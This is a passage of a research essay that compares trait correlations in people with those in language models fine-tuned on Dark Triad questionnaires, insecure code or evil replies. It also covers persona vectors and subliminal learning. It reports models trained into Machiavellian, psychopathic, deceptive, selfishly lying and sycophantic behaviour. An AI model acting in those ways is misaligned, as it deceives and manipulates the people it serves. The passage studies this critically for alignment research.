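In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave some of the same tests to people and to fine-tuned models. The Dark Triad consists of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The researchers gave 318 people personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas and games that rewarded lying. They then fine-tuned seven chat models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on other questionnaires about the three traits, with the most extreme answer given for each item. The Machiavellian training set had only 36 items.

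The table shows how much each kind of training raised average scores on a separate Dark Triad questionnaire with a 1-to-5 scale.

| Trained on | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 1.49 | 0.95 | 1.70 |
| Narcissism | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| Psychopathy | 1.23 | 0.79 | 1.42 |
| All three | 1.26 | 1.11 | 1.41 |

Training on any one of the three traits raised all three. Lulla and colleagues think this resembles the pattern in their human sample, where Machiavellianism and psychopathy were more closely linked to each other than to narcissism. The table partly supports this, since training on either of those two traits raised the other more than it raised narcissism. But with only three possible pairs, the closest pair would match by chance one time in three.

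Other details fit less well. Training on Machiavellianism raised psychopathy more than training on psychopathy did, and training on narcissism raised psychopathy more than it raised narcissism. This looks more like a general shift towards bad answers than three distinct traits with human-like links. The psychopathy training may have been weaker because OpenAI's usage policies forced the researchers to drop 20 of the 64 psychopathy items for its models, which could explain part of the pattern.

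The empathy comparison is similarly mixed. One empathy score is lower when someone takes pleasure in other people's pain. Low scores in people were most strongly associated with psychopathy, but in the models, training on Machiavellianism lowered the score the most, from 4.64 to 2.39, while training on psychopathy lowered it to 2.89.

The models trained on narcissism told the most selfish lies, and selfish lying was also associated with narcissism in people. But the statistical model behind the human result predicted narcissism in new participants slightly worse than guessing the average ($R^2=-0.09$). Because the human result is so unreliable, its agreement with the result from the trained models is weak evidence of a shared pattern.

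Deception may be a clearer difference between networks and people. Horsten and colleagues describe Machiavellianism as almost completely absorbed by the dark factor, and their questionnaire for it includes a liking for "clever manipulation". The results for networks conflict. Deception stood apart from most other behaviours in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, whose deception test is open to doubt, but it was closest to the common factor in *Pressure Reveals Character*. Whether networks appear to match people here depends on which models researchers compare and how they measure deception.

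### Text as a carrier of human correlations

The patterns in people and networks may be similar because people write the text that models learn from. If genes and upbringing make cruelty and dishonesty go together in people, writers may notice, and a model can learn the association from what they write. Human genes would then be an indirect cause of the model's correlations. This weakens the argument from different causes, because the causes are not fully independent.

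Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, found strong evidence that models learn such associations. They used millions of ratings in which volunteers placed 2,000 fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave, and calculated the correlation between each pair of traits across characters. They then had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct act out both ends of each scale and extracted a persona vector for each trait. Across 385 traits, the similarities between these vectors correlated at 0.77 with the correlations in the human ratings. Near-synonyms such as "kind" and "nice" could inflate this figure, but it was still 0.71 after the researchers removed comparisons within groups of closely related traits.

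The prompts also told the model to play well-known characters with extreme ratings on the trait, such as Petyr Baelish for cunning. This could have brought in those characters' other traits and made the match look closer. On 220 traits that allowed a comparison, the correlation was 0.78 with character names and 0.64 without them. The names seem to have raised the correlation, but most of the agreement remained without them.

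These ratings measure people's impressions of fictional characters, and fictional villains may well combine more vices than real offenders do. Models may also exaggerate the links they learn. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) compared correlations between psychological scales in human data and in scores generated by language models. The correlations in the generated scores had the same signs but were stronger. So even if a model's traits go together as people's do, the strength of the human links could be a poor guide to the strength of the model's.

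A model's behaviour can also differ from what it represents. Geng and colleagues note that they did not test whether the model uses the geometry they found. The steering experiment with nervousness and carelessness showed that two vectors can overlap much more than the behaviours they produce. The vectors also seem to capture how someone talks more than what they are like. When the researchers applied the vectors to dialogue from characters not used to build them, Aladdin's clever lines made him look studious and disciplined, although people rated him as spontaneous.

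*Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that could help close this gap. It predicts each of a model's self-rated traits from the other 463, using correlations from human ratings of 2,000 characters, then measures how well the predictions match the model's actual ratings. Researchers could apply the same method to changes in behaviour across many fine-tuned versions of one model. If human correlations predicted which behaviours changed together better than a single "good or bad" score did, that would supply the evidence missing from the reply. Beating chance would not be enough, because almost any measure of general badness would do that.

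### What training predicts and genes do not

A cause that lies in training leads us to expect several things that a genetic cause does not:

- Traits can change together within a few gradient steps, as in the insecure-code run that took 43 steps.
- Further training can quickly reverse the change, as secure code did in GPT-4o.
- The size of the change can depend on the format of the data, even when the content is the same.
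- Training can create links that have no obvious counterpart in people, such as the one between number sequences and a fondness for owls in subliminal learning.
- The links can differ between base models.

Fast change and quick reversal are good evidence that training is the cause, but only weak evidence of whether the pattern is human. A model could acquire a whole human-like character in 40 steps and lose it in another 40. The evidence for quick reversal is also weaker than it first looked, because Rao and colleagues found an effect of reply length.

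Dependence on format is a more direct problem for the human comparison. The dark factor gives no reason to expect bad medical advice to have a weaker effect on a person's character when it is written as a Python function. Unexpected links also count against the comparison, but only if text can't explain them. For example, stories might link a taste for unpopular music with malice even if the two don't go together in real people. Subliminal learning is the stronger example, because the association between the numbers and owls seems to come largely from the models themselves.

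Some evidence suggests that the effects of fine-tuning differ between base models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, harmful fine-tuning changed Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B by similar amounts overall, but sycophancy shifted by only 0.005 in Gemma and by 0.223 in Qwen. The results also varied with the training data. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between the shift in deception and the average shift was 0.81 after training on openly evil replies and −0.19 after training on insecure code. With only eight models, much of the difference between these correlations could be chance.

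Human correlations can also differ between populations, because the heritabilities and environmental influences in the formula can differ. Base models can therefore vary somewhat and still show a broadly human pattern. Repeated training runs would show how much of the variation is real. If models trained on much the same text consistently had different links between traits, the text alone could not explain the differences, and developers would have to measure the links in each model.
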